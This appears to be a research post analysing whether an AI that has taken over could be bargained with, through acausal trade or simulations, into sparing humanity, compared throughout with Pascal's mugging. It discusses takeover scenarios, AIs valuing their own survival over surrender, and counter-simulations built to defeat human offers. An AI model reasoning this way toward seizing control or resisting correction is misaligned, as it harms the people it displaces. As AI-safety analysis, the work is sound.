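The table shows how much the winners would have to give for the AI to break even, assuming that sparing humanity uses a hundred-millionth of the AI's universe and that all the winners give, but only to AIs that spare their humans.

| Winners' measure | Where the figure comes from | Share of their wealth needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Greenblatt's first guess for evolved life | 1 in 50 million |
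| 1% | Greenblatt's cautious figure for evolved life | 1 in a million |
| 0.1% | Greenblatt's lower limit for an insurance pool in a bad case | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | Matolcsi's example of a measure that makes trade hard | 10 times everything they own |
| 1 in 10 billion | Greenblatt's argument from the value of safety work | 100 times everything they own |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | Soares's limit for buying a star | Nearly 400 trillion times everything they own |

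Under the first three estimates, the deal is still an ordinary gamble. If only one winner in ten would honour the deal, a 1 per cent measure of winners becomes a 0.1 per cent measure of winners who honour it, and they could still offer the AI enough. Under any of the last three, an AI that minds delay would refuse the deal because nobody could offer it enough.

An AI that doesn't mind waiting might accept a deal at odds as small as those in Pascal's mugging. If it gives up only the Earth, winners with a measure of 2⁻⁷⁵ could still offer it everything they own, which on average would be worth roughly 13,000 times what it gave up. It would accept unless it treats a small measure differently from a small probability.

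The AI will also be unsure which estimate is right. If it gives 10 per cent credence to Greenblatt's 1 per cent figure and assumes there are no payers otherwise, the average measure is still 0.1 per cent. To bring the average below one in a billion, it would have to be more than 99.99999 per cent sure that the 1 per cent figure was wrong. A mature superintelligence might become that sure after studying how civilisations develop. A young AI that knows too little to predict its payers in detail probably also knows too little to be nearly certain that they don't exist.

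## Does running many simulations turn the deal back into a mugging?

If winners are rare, few of them can reward an AI for sparing its humans, but Matolcsi's simulations seem to offer a way around this. The winners can't increase their own measure, but they can simulate the takeover many times in the part of reality they control, until most of the AIs that seem to have conquered an Earth are simulated. An AI that seems to have conquered an Earth should then think it is probably being tested in a simulation, however rare the winners are.

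Matolcsi gave an example in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Suppose evolved life keeps control of its AI in half of all branches, and runs two simulations of an AI takeover in each of those branches. In 100 branches there are 50 real takeovers and 100 simulated ones, so an AI that knows only that it has taken over a planet should think it has a two in three chance of being in a simulation. Matolcsi argued that the other facts it knows, such as the strength of gravity and the name of its creator, shouldn't change this estimate, because each fact is as surprising in a simulation as it is in reality.

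A commenter called dxu thought this neglected the penalty that Solomonoff induction puts on longer programs. A program that picks out a real AI has to compute the multiverse and locate a branch, and one that picks out a simulated AI also has to locate the simulation inside the branch. Matolcsi replied that locating a server on a distant planet should take about as much information as locating the Earth, and that if the computers were the problem, the winners could let life evolve on a physical planet under a shell of fake stars and watch what its AI did. This reply seems fair when both planets are in the same branch. But if winners have only a billionth of the measure, each of their planets counts for a billionth as much as a planet that exists in nearly every branch, and they would need a billion of them to raise the AI's credence that it is on one to one half.

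### A trillion simulations in a billionth of reality

Soares accepted that the survivors could run that many simulations, but denied that it would help them. He supposed that humanity survives in one branch in a billion and that the survivors simulate the AI a trillion times, which makes simulated copies 1,000 times as common as real ones. He gave the example while he still thought the AI had to give up its whole universe, but it also works if the AI gives up far less. Suppose sparing humanity takes a hundred-millionth of a universe. If the survivors hand over everything they own, that averages a billionth of a universe for each real AI, a tenth of what each gives up by sparing humanity. So the AI can lose by sparing its humans even if it is 99.9 per cent sure that it is in a simulation.

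This is possible because the simulated AIs have to share what the survivors give them. The table assumes that the survivors divide their entire universe equally among these AIs.

| Simulations run | AI's credence that it is in one | Payment to each simulated AI | Expected payment ÷ expected price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 universe | 1/10 |
| 1 billion | 50% | 1 billionth of a universe | 1/10 |
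| 1 trillion | 99.9% | 1 trillionth of a universe | 1/10 |

Suppose winners have measure m, run N simulations, and give the simulated AIs V in total. The odds that the AI is in a simulation are then about mN to 1, and each simulated AI receives V/N. The product is about mV, which doesn't depend on the number of simulations.

Running more simulations strengthens the ten-planet offer, but only because the winners give ten planets for each simulation. If the winners have a billionth of the measure, they need 100 million simulations to raise the AI's credence that it is in a simulation to the break-even figure of 1/11. They then owe a billion planets. Since they exist in only a billionth of reality, this averages one planet for each real AI, which is exactly what the AI gives up.

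Matolcsi agreed that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that maximises expected resources. Such an AI would be equally happy whether the winners predicted its behaviour once and gave it ten million planets, or ran a million simulations and gave it ten planets in each. He would still run the million simulations, because the first AI to take over might not reason like this, and dividing up the planets takes almost no extra resources. He also thought it about 50 per cent likely that the winners would need simulations anyway, to find out what the AIs in other branches wanted and which of them spared people. Habryka considered the mass simulations "mostly a distraction" from the trade between branches.

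### AIs that care about their own copies

Some rewards don't shrink when more copies share them. An AI might care only about staying switched on or protecting its reward signal, and a server could provide either. The winners in Soares's example could keep a trillion such AIs running without giving each of them a planet. If the AI judges its prospects by counting copies, it will see a 99.9 per cent chance that the winners control what happens to it, even though they control only a billionth of reality.

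Matolcsi thought people could ask much more of an AI like this than to leave the Earth alone. They could ask it to build a successor that shares human aims, instruct the successor to protect the original AI, and hand over power. In the simulations, the winners would guarantee the survival of any AI that did this. An AI that merely spared its humans would have a 50 per cent chance of survival, and one that harmed them unnecessarily would have at most a 25 per cent chance.

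Surrender is the AI's better choice at quite ordinary odds. Let s be the AI's credence that it is in one of these simulations, and suppose that in the real world it would be certain to survive if it kept power. Even if surrendering in the real world meant certain destruction, surrender would give it a better chance of survival than merely sparing the humans whenever s was above 2/3. If the successor in the real world would protect it nine times out of ten, s would only have to exceed 1/6.

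The AI gives up the whole universe in this deal, so nobody can defend the deal as a small sacrifice. It still isn't a Pascal's mugging by the usual definition, because the probability is high. But whoever offers the deal has raised that probability by running copies that take little compute, and could raise it further by running more. Bostrom's mugger, by contrast, had to promise a larger reward to overcome Pascal's doubts. The subject was still current in February 2026, when the post *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* linked to Matolcsi's.

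### Threats and offers

Soares thought that a sound reasoner that cared about its copies' experiences would refuse, because the scheme would amount to a threat. An offer leaves the AI no worse off than if nobody had approached it, whether or not it accepts, while a threat leaves it worse off unless it gives in. Making the threat is worthwhile only if the AI is likely to give in, so an AI known to refuse gives nobody a reason to run the simulations and avoids the harm.

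Matolcsi tried to design his scheme to pass this test. He wants every simulated AI to end up better off for having existed, partly for moral reasons and partly so that other agents don't treat the bargain as a threat. An AI that fails can usually retire to a server. The deal is clearly an offer to his paperclip maximiser, since the winners make more paperclips if it agrees and don't destroy any if it refuses.

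An AI that wants to survive is a harder case, because whether the simulations are an offer or a threat depends on how it values survival. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated copies for each real one, and the AI refuses to cooperate. A quarter of the simulated copies survive, along with the real one, which makes 251 survivors out of 1,001. If the AI wants as many surviving copies as possible, the simulations are an offer, because without them there would be only one survivor. If it cares about the chance that a given copy survives, they are a threat, because they reduce that chance from 100 per cent to about 25 per cent.

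Greenblatt accepted that simulating an AI could be a threat if the AI cares about what its copies experience. He thought people could probably still make a deal with AIs that were happy to be simulated in return for a millionth of a universe or so. Matolcsi's principle is that he would never create an AI that was miserable and could not come to be glad it existed, so a real AI in that condition could work out that it wasn't in one of his simulations and kill everyone.

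Matolcsi was less sure about another idea, tampering with the simulated AIs' thinking so that they always concluded humanity had little chance of success. A real AI that reached the same conclusion would then have reason to distrust it. He doubted that the tampering was ethical. Soares thought that interfering heavily with an AI's internal checks would come close to a threat and make trade harder.

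### Open to every simulator

One commenter said that Matolcsi's AI would fall for any Pascal's mugger. The commenter's point was that an AI that accepts arguments of this kind will be selected out before it can take over the world, whether or not a rational agent ought to accept them.

This objection is weak against an AI that weighs resources. Someone who claims to be running a trillion copies of such an AI gives it no reason to obey unless he could plausibly own enough matter to reward it. The objection is stronger against an AI that counts its copies. While such an AI was still in the laboratory, people could promise it that their descendants would simulate it and reward it for behaving well. Matolcsi includes a promise like this. If a capable AI in a simulation chooses not to scheme, and lets its makers train its old aims away, the winners will restore the earlier version outside the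 simulation and reward it at least as well as one that took over and surrendered. If the promise worked, the AI wouldn't take over. The AIs that did take over would mostly be ones that such promises had failed to persuade, so humanity would need some other way to persuade them.

Matolcsi saw some selection in the other direction, guessing that an AI that dismissed anything it couldn't see couldn't carry out a plot complicated enough to escape its owners. But he admitted that some people who are very shrewd about politics and deception would never take a simulation argument seriously.

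Soares made a related objection to relying on flawed AIs. If the scheme needs the AI to be irrational in one precise way, someone has to make it irrational in that way and keep it so. He thought people were about as likely to manage this as to give the AI good aims.

Greenblatt expected causal reasoners that respond to simulation arguments to "get mugged for all of their stuff" because simulators would compete. If humans can obtain a universe from such an AI by using a little compute to run some copies of it, so can anyone else with computers, and each simulator will run more copies or offer better terms to outdo the rest. The bidding goes on until simulators spend about as much to win the AI's resources as those resources are worth, so humanity no longer gets a bargain. People could still trade with whoever ended up owning the resources. He concluded that humans should look for trades that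 benefit both sides. The trade between branches is one of these, and it doesn't depend on making the AI doubt whether it is in a simulation.

Matolcsi had hoped that the first AI to take over might make its concessions to humans before "outer gods" took the rest. He thought there was a decent chance that this AI would reason causally and that the first simulator it thought of would be a successful human civilisation. After Greenblatt's criticism, he thought this less likely.

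*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a post from April 2025, includes an argument that would give humans this head start. A distant civilisation gains nothing by simulating a causal AI unless the AI can find out about the simulation. The AI could find out by simulating that civilisation, but a causal reasoner has no motive to start a trade this way. Humans have left their promise where the AI will read it, so at first they are the only ones it knows are offering a deal. They might use this time to persuade it to become an updateless agent that trades on humanity's behalf and keeps a fixed share of the universe for paperclips. The argument's weakness is that the AI can speculate about simulators who have left no message. Matolcsi's promise is good evidence that some humans would run the simulations, but it doesn't show that nobody else would.

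The number of competitors also depends on why anyone would simulate the Earth. The AI researcher Tom Davidson argued in a short 2026 post, *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, that the purpose hardly matters. Our world is at the point just before civilisation can make permanent deals, so even a simulation made for entertainment would show who ended up in power and what they wanted. Civilisations that trade acausally would offer their neighbours something in return for this information.

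If he is right, an AI has more reason to think that somebody with resources will learn how it behaves, but no more reason to think that these potential buyers care about humans, since they might want anything. A larger audience also makes the competition Greenblatt describes worse.

One critic replied that nobody has a satisfactory decision theory from which to derive acausal trade, and that whoever runs the simulation may follow a theory that rules it out. A defender answered that trade needs only some powerful agents to take part. The defender added that even causal reasoners can trade through simulations, and that evidential and updateless reasoning both seem at first sight to favour acausal trade.

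The same critic objected that there are too many civilisations for any one of them to simulate them all, so each can only simulate a sample. A civilisation could therefore save its resources and still benefit from the generosity of others that had never simulated it, and if enough did this, trade would collapse. The defender replied that if every civilisation simulated a million others, each would on average appear in a million simulations. Civilisations could then reward only those they saw rewarding others, though the defender wasn't sure that anyone could set this up.

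### Counter-simulations

Lucius Bushnaq argued in a comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that an AI that has wiped out humanity can also run simulations of young AIs, to reassure its earlier self that it is free to do as it likes. The simulations can be short and crude as long as they fool a young AI.

Bushnaq pointed out that the AI has a large advantage if it usually wins. Suppose humanity wins in one branch in 1,000 and runs a million simulations there. The AI can limit these to about 1 per cent of all simulations by running only 100,000 in each branch where it wins.

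Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources compared with rewarding the AIs inside them. The arithmetic supports him. If a young AI is equally likely to be in the real world or the human simulation, it can expect to gain five planets and lose half a planet from the ten-planet offer. Now suppose its older self runs so many simulations without rewards that those two chances fall to 1 per cent each. The young AI can then expect to gain a tenth of a planet and lose a hundredth. The ratio is still ten to one, because in the other 98 per cent of cases no real planet depends on its choice.

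The older AI could change the decision only by rewarding its younger selves for refusing the human offer. If they all want paperclips, it would be giving them planets it was going to turn into paperclips anyway, to persuade them to refuse a trade that would yield more paperclips. Bushnaq doubted that the contest would take place. He expected an AI with a good decision theory to do whatever led to the most paperclips, however many copies anyone ran. He thought only humanity's chance of winning and the amount it offers should affect how long the AI lets people live.

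Counter-simulations are more of a danger when the AI wants to survive. Matolcsi noted in his post that such an AI might conquer the universe, run many simulations of its own youth and grant eternal life to every copy, and he didn't know how to reason about that strategy. If 98 per cent of its copies were in its own simulations and could count on living as long as they kept power, surrendering to humans would be a terrible risk. But sparing the Earth would hardly affect its safety in those simulations, and would double its chance of survival in the 1 per cent that humans were running. The AI might therefore still accept that smaller request, unless its older self specifically rewarded copies that killed everyone.

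### Rewards from outside known logic

The main proposal in *Karma Tests* addresses the case of an AI that is certain humans could never have won. A friendly superintelligence would run simulations whose inhabitants can't notice that parts of mathematics and logic are missing or altered. Some of them, such as a cabal of wizards in a world where magic appears to be a mathematical necessity, would believe that they ruled everything and that no rival was possible. If they treated weaker creatures kindly, the superintelligence would reveal itself and give them resources in the outer world. Otherwise they would get less, but nobody would punish them. A real AI could then never be sure that it wasn't in a similar test, even if it had apparently proved that humans always lose.

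The post claims that most causal reasoners and most updateless agents with bounded utility would respond. It calls the idea "far more realistic than Pascal's Mugging", but also suggests that the reward could be a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros) times more paperclips. A commenter objected that a trick devised by humans to fool a superintelligence would be poor evidence of what exists outside. The reply was that the AI needs to see only a very remote possibility that it can't rule out, and that this would be enough to make it spend a billionth of the universe on kindness.

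This is much closer to a Pascal's mugging than anything in Matolcsi's original scheme. The AI would give up very little, but the probability of getting anything in return is also tiny, and the argument depends on a reward that no known stock of matter could supply. As with Bostrom's mugger, there is no limit to what such simulators might own, so an AI with linear utility that accepted the reasoning would have no obvious point at which to stop making such deals.

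Matolcsi, whom the post invited to respond, thought the idea might be worth trying eventually, but he doubted that the AI could work out what to do. If the simulators can alter logic, the AI can't trust its idea of what counts as an agent. The simulators might, for example, be crystal people who want it to protect rocks. The reply was that the AI could be kind to every weaker agent, because 10²² stars leave plenty of room. Matolcsi answered that there wouldn't be enough room if "agent" and "existing" could mean almost anything. He preferred to start with parties whose wishes are easier to guess, such as the winning humans and AIs in branches that split from ours on the day ChatGPT came out. These parties could settle their own deals first and then trade with more distant branches. Beings with a different logic would come last, and he thought there was a decent chance that trade with them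 wouldn't work at all.

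## Would rules that refuse muggers also refuse the sparing deal?

Someone who wants to turn down Pascal's mugger without giving up expected value altogether has several rules to choose from, and an AI might follow one of them too. If sparing deals differ in kind from muggings, such an AI should refuse the mugger and still leave its humans alive. Three deals make this easy to check:

- The 50 per cent deal: payers hold half of all measure. The AI gives up a hundred-millionth of a universe, and each payer gives 1,000 times that much. On average, the AI receives 500 times the price.
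- The 1 per cent deal: the price and payment are the same, but payers hold only 1 per cent of all measure, Greenblatt's cautious figure for evolved life. The AI receives ten times the price on average.
- The 2⁻⁷⁵ deal: payers are as rare as in Soares's example of 75 lucky coin tosses, and they offer everything they own. The AI gives up only the Earth, about two parts in 10²⁷ of its universe, and receives about 13,000 times that on average.

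Suppose the AI treats the payers' measure as its probability of being paid. If it has linear utility and no rule against muggings, it accepts all three. It also accepts the final offer of Bostrom's mugger, which has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being honored but an average return of 100 times the price.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Probability discounting means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton recommends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, on the ground that people who maximise expected utility can end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a doctoral thesis, lists three proposed thresholds:

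- The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day, because reasonable people ignore it.
- Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. A 47-year-old man is more likely than a 37-year-old to die in the next 24 hours by that amount, and he thought the difference would keep nobody awake.
- Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the right figure can vary from person to person within reason.

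All three thresholds give the same answers. The probabilities of the 50 per cent and 1 per cent deals are far above Buffon's threshold, the highest of the three, so both deals pass. The 2⁻⁷⁵ deal and the mugger both fail. Monton's threshold is about 19 million times the deal's probability but only five times the mugger's, so under that threshold Pascal would have handed over his wallet if he had found the mugger ten times more believable. Kosonen similarly objects that a large enough prize can still outweigh any certain payoff when its probability is just above the threshold, and that nobody would find acting on that probability much more sensible than acting on one just below.

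Monton's reason for discounting is weaker when the agent gives up little. In a dialogue that opens Kosonen's thesis, Satan offers Pascal a tiny chance of creating an enormous number of happy planets, in exchange for the near certainty that everyone on Earth will be tortured for 50 years. Pascal accepts, and Satan promises to return with the same offer every 50 years. An AI that accepted the 2⁻⁷⁵ deal would almost certainly lose a planet, but it would still have about as many resources as before.

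A harder problem for discounting is how to divide up the possibilities. Suppose the rewards in the 1 per cent deal come from a million different kinds of civilisation, each with a hundred-millionth of all measure. An AI that applied Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold to one kind at a time would ignore them all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, also objects that the results of discounting depend on how one describes the world. As a remedy, Kosonen suggests counting outcomes with the same utility as one outcome. Identical rewards would then count as one outcome with a probability of 1 per cent, so the civilisations offering them would have a reason to agree on a standard offer.

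In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen describes another version, tail discounting, which ranks outcomes and ignores only the very best and very worst. Payers could then offer different amounts, and the AI would disregard only the few most generous offers. But an agent that discounts tails can end up paying for something it could have kept for free, because combining several gambles can push the probabilities of their outcomes below the threshold.

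Discounting small probabilities could also make humans seem less threatening to an AI. If an AI counts every probability, the expected loss from a one in a million chance that living humans would bring it down is a hundred times what it would give up in the first two deals. An AI that used Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold would treat that risk as zero, unless it added up the risk over many years and the total exceeded the threshold.

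### A ceiling on utility

If utility is bounded, meaning that no outcome's utility can exceed a certain finite number, Bostrom's mugger can't make his offer much better however many happy days he promises. Kosonen notes that standard axioms for expected utility theory require such a bound, so the unbounded utility that makes muggings possible is the less orthodox assumption.

An AI with a universe could still accept a deal for more resources, even if it is close to the most value it can get from them. If each further planet is worth almost nothing to the AI, so is the planet it gives up. Whether the deal is attractive depends on how quickly the value of further resources falls over the amount the AI is offered.

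An AI that owns x universes might have utility 1 − e^(−x/k), which approaches but never reaches 1 and flattens sooner when k is smaller. However much the AI owns, all the utility it could still gain is worth k universes at its current marginal rate. If k is 1, gaining a whole universe is worth about 0.63 of a universe at that rate, and the AI accepts all three deals. The 2⁻⁷⁵ deal still returns about 8,400 times what the AI gives up.

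If k is a hundred-thousandth, the AI is almost at its ceiling. It still accepts the 1 per cent deal, which returns 6.3 times what the AI gives up instead of ten times, and the 50 per cent deal, which returns 316 times. But it refuses the 2⁻⁷⁵ deal, because no payment can be worth more than a hundred-thousandth of a universe, and 2⁻⁷⁵ of that is about an eighth of the value of the Earth.

A different curve with a ceiling reverses that last result. If the AI's utility is x/(x + k) and k is again a hundred-thousandth of a universe, an AI with one universe already has 99.999 per cent of the maximum utility. But the value of further resources falls more slowly, so a second universe would still add about half the utility it would add if marginal utility stayed at its current level. The AI accepts the 2⁻⁷⁵ deal because the expected return is about 6,600 times what it gives up. A Pascal with either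 curve would refuse the mugger if k were a million happy days and he had a normal lifespan ahead of him, because a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of all the utility he could still gain would be worth about 10⁻¹⁰ of a day.

Some AIs would refuse the deal even if the return were guaranteed. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as its universe could hold, and no more, would lose by giving up the Earth and gain nothing from what it received in exchange. An AI that could meet its target with half the universe would be indifferent to both the loss and the return.

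In the simulation version, a ceiling on utility can make the AI more willing to act on small probabilities. Suppose its utility is x/(x + k), where x is the resources it owns in the real world and k is a hundredth of a universe. If the AI is real, it owns a universe, and losing a planet barely lowers its utility. If it is simulated, it owns practically nothing, and each planet is worth about 10,000 times as much to it. The break-even credence for the ten-planet offer therefore falls from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 100,000. Kosonen treats a related result as a drawback of bounded utility, since someone may prefer a small chance of a modest improvement in a world where things have gone badly to a large chance of a great improvement in one where they have gone well. An AI that cared about all the paperclips in existence would value a planet about equally in both cases, because the total would be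 much the same whether it was real or simulated.

Kosonen's other objections to bounded utility are mostly moral. For example, a ceiling on utility can imply that an extra headache matters more than an equally likely addition of a vast number of happy lives, if a great many happy lives would exist anyway. That may be a good reason for people to reject bounded utility as an ethical theory, but it gives a paperclip maximiser no reason to change its preferences.

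### Penalising claims of vast influence

Robin Hanson proposed another remedy in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, and Yudkowsky examined it in *Pascal's Muggle* as the "leverage penalty". If one person decides what happens to N others, only about one in N of the people involved is the one deciding. The claim that you are that person should therefore start with a probability about N times lower. If the stranger threatens more people, the probability falls as fast as the stakes rise, so his claim becomes more important only if he provides better evidence.

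Bostrom's mugger promises happy days to Pascal himself, but the same reasoning can apply to days. Someone who will live for 10¹⁸ days would very rarely find himself on the one day that decides whether he gets them.

The leverage penalty hardly affects the three sparing deals. In the 1 per cent deal, 99 units of measure lack payers for every one that has them. If an AI has taken over in all 99, many AIs are dealing with each payer, and none of them has unusual influence over a huge number of other parties. The payers are even more outnumbered in the 2⁻⁷⁵ deal. An AI that relied only on this penalty would therefore accept all three deals, including the one with odds millions of times worse than the mugger's. The post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* concedes that giving large payoffs a lower starting probability can still leave some long shots worth taking.

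The penalty matters much more if the simulators' world is vastly larger than the AI's. If they promise a googolplex times more paperclips for sparing one planet, as in *Karma Tests*, almost everything at stake depends on one decision by a tiny agent. Hanson's argument counts people, so it would need to be adapted to apply to paperclips. A version that counted decisions might work, since few decisions can each control a googolplex times the resources of the agent that makes them.

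An AI that had taken over a universe might also apply the penalty to itself. Hardly anyone ever gets to decide the fate of billions of galaxies, so perhaps it should suspect that it doesn't either. This would slightly support the simulation version, although the AI would also have to weigh all the evidence it had of its conquest.

Yudkowsky worried that the penalty could make someone impossible to convince. Suppose a shabby stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for $5, and the listener starts with a probability below one in a googolplex that the offer is real. The listener would remain unconvinced even if the stranger made a giant silhouette appear in the sky. Trading partners of about the AI's size don't raise this problem, because ordinary evidence could persuade the AI that they exist.

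### Giving less weight to unlikely gains

In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, a rational agent can give bad outcomes more weight than expected value does. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. If the weight is the square of the probability, an improvement with a 50 per cent chance counts for a quarter of its value, and one with a 10 per cent chance counts for a hundredth.

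Suppose an AI that spares humanity has a 5 per cent chance of receiving 100 times what it gives up. On average, it receives five times what it gives up, so it gains from the deal. But if it weights outcomes by the square of their probability, the return counts for only 0.0025 × 100, or a quarter of what it gives up, and it refuses. It would need at least a 10 per cent chance to accept.

Under the same weighting, the AI still accepts the 50 per cent deal, because the payment counts for 250 times the price. It refuses the 1 per cent deal, where the payment counts for only a tenth of the price. The payers could change that by offering more than 10,000 times the price instead of 1,000, which would take just over a ten-thousandth of their wealth. They can't raise their offer in the 2⁻⁷⁵ deal, because they already offer everything, and that payment counts for only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the price.

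Squared weights also raise the minimum probability at which parties with one universe each can make an acceptable offer, from c to the square root of c. If sparing humanity takes a hundred-millionth of a universe, the minimum rises from one in 100 million to one in 10,000. The mugger's final offer also fails, but he could overcome Pascal's caution by promising more than 10³² utils.

The table shows how an AI that follows each rule responds if it treats measure as probability.

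| Rule | Mugger's final offer | 50 per cent deal | 1 per cent deal | 2⁻⁷⁵ deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear expected utility | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Discounting, at any of the three thresholds | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Bounded utility | Refuses, with a ceiling on a human scale | Accepts on both smooth curves | Accepts on both smooth curves | Depends on the curve |
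| Leverage penalty | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Squared probabilities | Refuses, until he promises over 10³² utils | Accepts | Refuses, until the payment is over 10,000 times the price | Refuses |

### A small chance or a small certain payment?

These results all depend on treating the payers' measure as the AI's probability of being paid, which may be a mistake in the trade version. If payers hold 1 per cent of all measure and keep their promises, they are certain to pay in the branches that contain them. The AI gives up a hundred-millionth of a universe in each branch where it wins and gets a hundred-thousandth of a universe in each branch that contains payers. An AI that values paperclips in proportion to the measure of the branches they are in may see this as a small, certain payment rather than a gamble.

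If so, probability discounting no longer applies, because there are no small probabilities to discount. Risk-averse weighting doesn't apply either, because there is no risk, so an AI that uses it no longer turns down the 1 per cent deal. With a ceiling on utility, the result depends on whether the utility curve applies to each branch separately or to the total across all branches. If it applies to the total, a payment of one universe in 2⁻⁷⁵ of reality changes the total so little that either smooth curve is practically straight over that range, and the AI accepts even where it refused before. The leverage penalty didn't block the deals in the first place. An AI that reasoned like this would accept all three deals under any of the four rules, unless its ceiling was so sharp that extra resources were worth nothing.

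One of Kosonen's examples suggests why this is reasonable. Someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. The bullet is extremely unlikely to hit any particular person, but it will probably hit somebody. If the shooter ignores each person's risk because it is tiny, he overlooks an injury that is likely to happen. In a similar case from the interview, defence systems each have a minute chance of stopping an asteroid, but together they would probably succeed. If every operator rounds that chance down to zero, nobody launches and the asteroid hits.

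The AIs in the 2⁻⁷⁵ deal are in much the same position. Suppose the branches are equal, and for each one that contains a payer, there are about 4 × 10²² in which an AI has won. If all these AIs give up the Earth, together they lose less than a ten-thousandth of a universe and gain a whole one. If each decides the payment is too unlikely to matter, they all miss a trade they would have accepted as a group.

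Still, an AI that took this view would have to treat every honest quantum lottery the same way. A ticket that won in one branch in a quadrillion would be a small certain payment, and the AI could not dismiss it just because it would probably see the ticket lose. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes two policies that people often combine: rounding down low objective chances, such as the chance that a fair coin lands heads 75 times in a row, and rounding down low credences about what the world is like. An AI that followed only the second policy would count the quantum lottery in full but could still ignore Bostrom's mugger. Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion is his credence that the mugger will pay up, not the share of branches in which he does. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, in which case nobody gets the happy days in any branch.

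The AI still has to estimate the payers' measure, and it can be wrong. Suppose it gives 10 per cent credence to payers holding 1 per cent of all measure, and otherwise expects no payers. An AI that squares only its credence must be offered more than 10,000 times the price, which is a ten-thousandth of each payer's wealth. An AI that multiplies the two figures to get a probability of one in a thousand, then squares that, must be offered more than a million times the price, which is a hundredth of each payer's wealth. For most of the figures people have suggested, doubts about whether payers exist may therefore matter more than how they are spread across reality.

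In the simulation version, an AI that cares only about the copy making the decision is gambling, because that copy may lose a planet and gain nothing. But an AI that chooses a policy for all its copies, and cares about what they achieve together, can see that the real copies will give up a planet and the simulated ones will receive the reward.

### What the rules give up

Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It can be reckless, so that any certain good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. It can be timid, so that an arbitrarily large gain is sometimes worth passing up to avoid a slight increase in risk. Or it can be non-transitive, so that A is better than B and B is better than C but A is not better than C.

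The difficulty arises in a series of offers, each promising twice as much as the one before but with a probability 1 per cent lower, so 50 per cent becomes 49.5. Each looks better than the last. If the series continues indefinitely and "better than" is transitive, a person who accepts every step ends up preferring a negligible chance of something enormous to a good chance of something large. To avoid this, they have to reject a particular step, however much it offers.

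A simulator with one universe can't continue the series for long. Suppose the AI gives up only the Earth, and the first offer is a 50 per cent chance of 1,000 planets. After 78 doublings, the simulator has too little left to double the reward again, and the probability is still about 23 per cent. An AI can accept every step without coming near the mugger's odds. It would reach those odds only if it accepted much smaller increases in reward for each loss of probability, or if it dealt with a simulator whose resources had no known limit.

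Linear utility is reckless if payoffs can grow without limit, because a large enough payoff can make up for any fixed probability, however small. Squaring the probabilities doesn't change this. Discounting small probabilities and bounding utility both avoid recklessness, but they are timid. Under Buffon's threshold, an AI might accept a 1 in 9,999 chance of getting 20,000 times what it gives up, yet refuse a 1 in 10,001 chance of getting a million times as much.

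In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson thinks the alternatives to recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, are worse. He argues that anyone who avoids it must decline trade-offs that seem attractive, and must either treat lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. On his account, their choices must also depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt, and they will often fail to rank options the way they already know they would if they learned more.

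The dependence on remote events could matter to an AI with bounded utility. If it cared about the total number of paperclips, the value of one more would depend on how many paperclips distant AIs had made. The post *Against difference making risk aversion* points out that such a total can include things an agent can't influence even acausally. With some utility functions, such as the exponential one, the extra paperclips reduce the value of what the AI gives up and what it receives by the same factor, so they don't affect the choice. With others, the AI might have to estimate the paperclip output of the whole multiverse before deciding whether to spare the Earth.

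Accepting fanaticism would not necessarily help humans. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that a fanatic who takes infinite value seriously should devote everything to pursuing tiny chances of it, since any such chance outweighs every finite reward. Humanity's offer would therefore matter to a fanatical paperclip maximiser only if sparing us and killing us were equally likely to produce infinitely many paperclips. If killing everyone improved those odds by one part in a googol, no finite number of planets could persuade it to spare us. Defenders of sparing deals therefore have some reason to hope that the AI follows a rule that would also protect it from muggers.

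### How language models respond

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to present a language model with Pascal's mugging, but two from 2026 examine something close to parts of the problem. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, winning $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, but people usually offer very little to play.

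Most models made low bids too. With the sampling temperature at 0.7, which allows some variation between answers, 26 of the 28 gave finite bids and the median was $10. At a temperature of zero, 25 gave finite bids and the median was $20. But when Huang and colleagues limited the game to 20 tosses, 26 models at temperature 0.7 and 25 at zero made bids in line with the exact expected value of $21. Many models therefore bid more for the game without its largest prizes.

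Someone who bids $21 gives full weight to outcomes with a probability of about one in a million. Buffon's threshold would lead to a bid of about $13, and Condorcet's to about $17. So in a game with a limit, most of these models behaved as if they had no rule for ignoring small probabilities, though some may have just calculated the expected value and reported it as their bid. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) argues that Pascal's mugging is a deeper problem than the St. Petersburg paradox, so a model that made sensible bids might still give in to a mugger.

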